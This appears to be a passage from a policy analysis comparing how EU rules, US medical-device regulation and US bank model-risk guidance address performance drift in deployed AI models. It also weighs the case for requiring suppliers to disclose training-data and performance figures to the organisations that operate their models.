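On 30 September 2025, the FDA published a request for comment on measuring how medical devices perform in real use. It observed that developers evaluate many devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The FDA asked what events should lead to closer checks, how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance, and how they combine automatic monitoring with expert review. It also asked about obstacles, incentives and patients' privacy. The FDA stressed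 that the request was for discussion and did not propose policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In *Request for Comments*, Newberger (2025) argued that answering many of these questions would require manufacturers to reveal information that might be confidential. Newberger, who writes for a blog that offers manufacturers legal help, also asked what authority the FDA would have to impose new duties on devices it had already authorised without them. Newberger argued that the duties that apply after sale should be the same for all devices, so special requirements for AI devices would need a change in the law. This is a serious objection to the FDA acting alone, but it does not show that existing duties are enough to detect drift.

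Those duties mostly cover harm that someone has recognised. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Harm from drift is often hard to trace to a device. If an AI system misses a few more tumours each month, each case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and only a comparison of rates would reveal the change.

A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation to sell a device for a substantially different purpose. It does not need one to supply the same device to another hospital for the same purpose, even if the patients or scanners there are different.

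### US banks

Banks have had formal guidance on monitoring models for longer than most industries. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011.

The regulators recommend two activities that cover much of what a bank can learn about drift. In ongoing monitoring, a bank checks whether a model still works as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors persist beyond the bank's own limits, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use and its limits further. This advice fits the move to Southtown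 better than the EU's rule on changes of purpose does, provided the bank recognises the move as a new use.

A bank is still responsible for this work when it buys a model. The regulators accept that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance. They do not require suppliers to provide this information, so the bank has to obtain it by contract or test the model itself.

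The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they left out generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew the agency's older material, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. It also announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

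The OCC partly filled the gap in November, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for national bank examiners. The title is a recent executive order's term for what officials previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and in it the OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the possible consequences of a failure and the degree of human oversight. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

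According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework imposes no requirements on banks. A bank may assess each use before it begins and again after a material change, and it may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. If a bank counts only changes to its own systems as material, a slump in the local economy would not prompt a new assessment.

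The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | EU high-risk systems | US medical devices | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for problems | Operator and developer, both by law | Manufacturer; hospitals must report serious harm | The bank, as recommended practice |
| What the developer must tell the operator about drift | Expected accuracy and circumstances that may change it | No specific duty | No specific duty |
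| What triggers action | Risk to health, safety or rights; serious incidents | Serious harm linked to the device | Errors beyond the bank's own limits |
| What happens in a new context | A new high-risk purpose can make the operator the provider | A substantially new purpose generally needs authorisation | The bank remains responsible and should consider further analysis |

### For and against stronger disclosure

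The case for stronger disclosure is that an operator needs little information to make the comparison. The lender would need to know only that half of the training applicants were type A, that 90% of type A and 30% of type B applicants repaid, and where and when the supplier collected the data. It could then compare the share of type A applicants with the share in new applications, and the repayment rates with its own results. Without these figures, the lender might make bad loans for a year before discovering that the model had never suited its customers.

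Suppliers do not always volunteer such information. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have few incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. If one hospital finds a fault, every other hospital with the same system may benefit from knowing, but the supplier may lose sales by telling them. Large buyers can demand the information in their contracts, but small ones often have to accept the supplier's terms. The same reasoning supports requiring suppliers to announce new versions, since operators of language models have had to infer some updates from changed answers.

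Confidentiality is a good reason to limit what suppliers disclose, and the AI Act protects trade secrets when an operator takes over a system. But this reason applies much more strongly to code or complete training data than to a short description of where the data came from and how well the model performed on them. The figures the lender needs would not let a competitor rebuild the model, and a supplier can show more sensitive material to a regulator or an independent tester.

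Cost is a stronger objection. Participants told NIST that thorough monitoring is expensive, that qualified staff are hard to find, and that the right measures differ from one use to another. A rule that suits a sepsis model may be useless for a chatbot. If developers had to list every limitation, they could also write pages of general warnings that would protect them in court without helping operators decide what to check.

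Small operators may benefit least from more documents. A community bank might have no one who can interpret a calibration slope, and too few defaults in a year to calculate one. State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions and risk levels for examining AI, but these do not give a bank more outcome data.

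Requiring the supplier to do the statistical work would make more sense for such operators. Each bank could send totals of approvals and defaults, and the supplier could compare them with the training figures and warn all its customers if repayment had changed. The bank would still have to report events the totals might hide, such as the closure of a local employer, but its loan officers could do that without statistical training.
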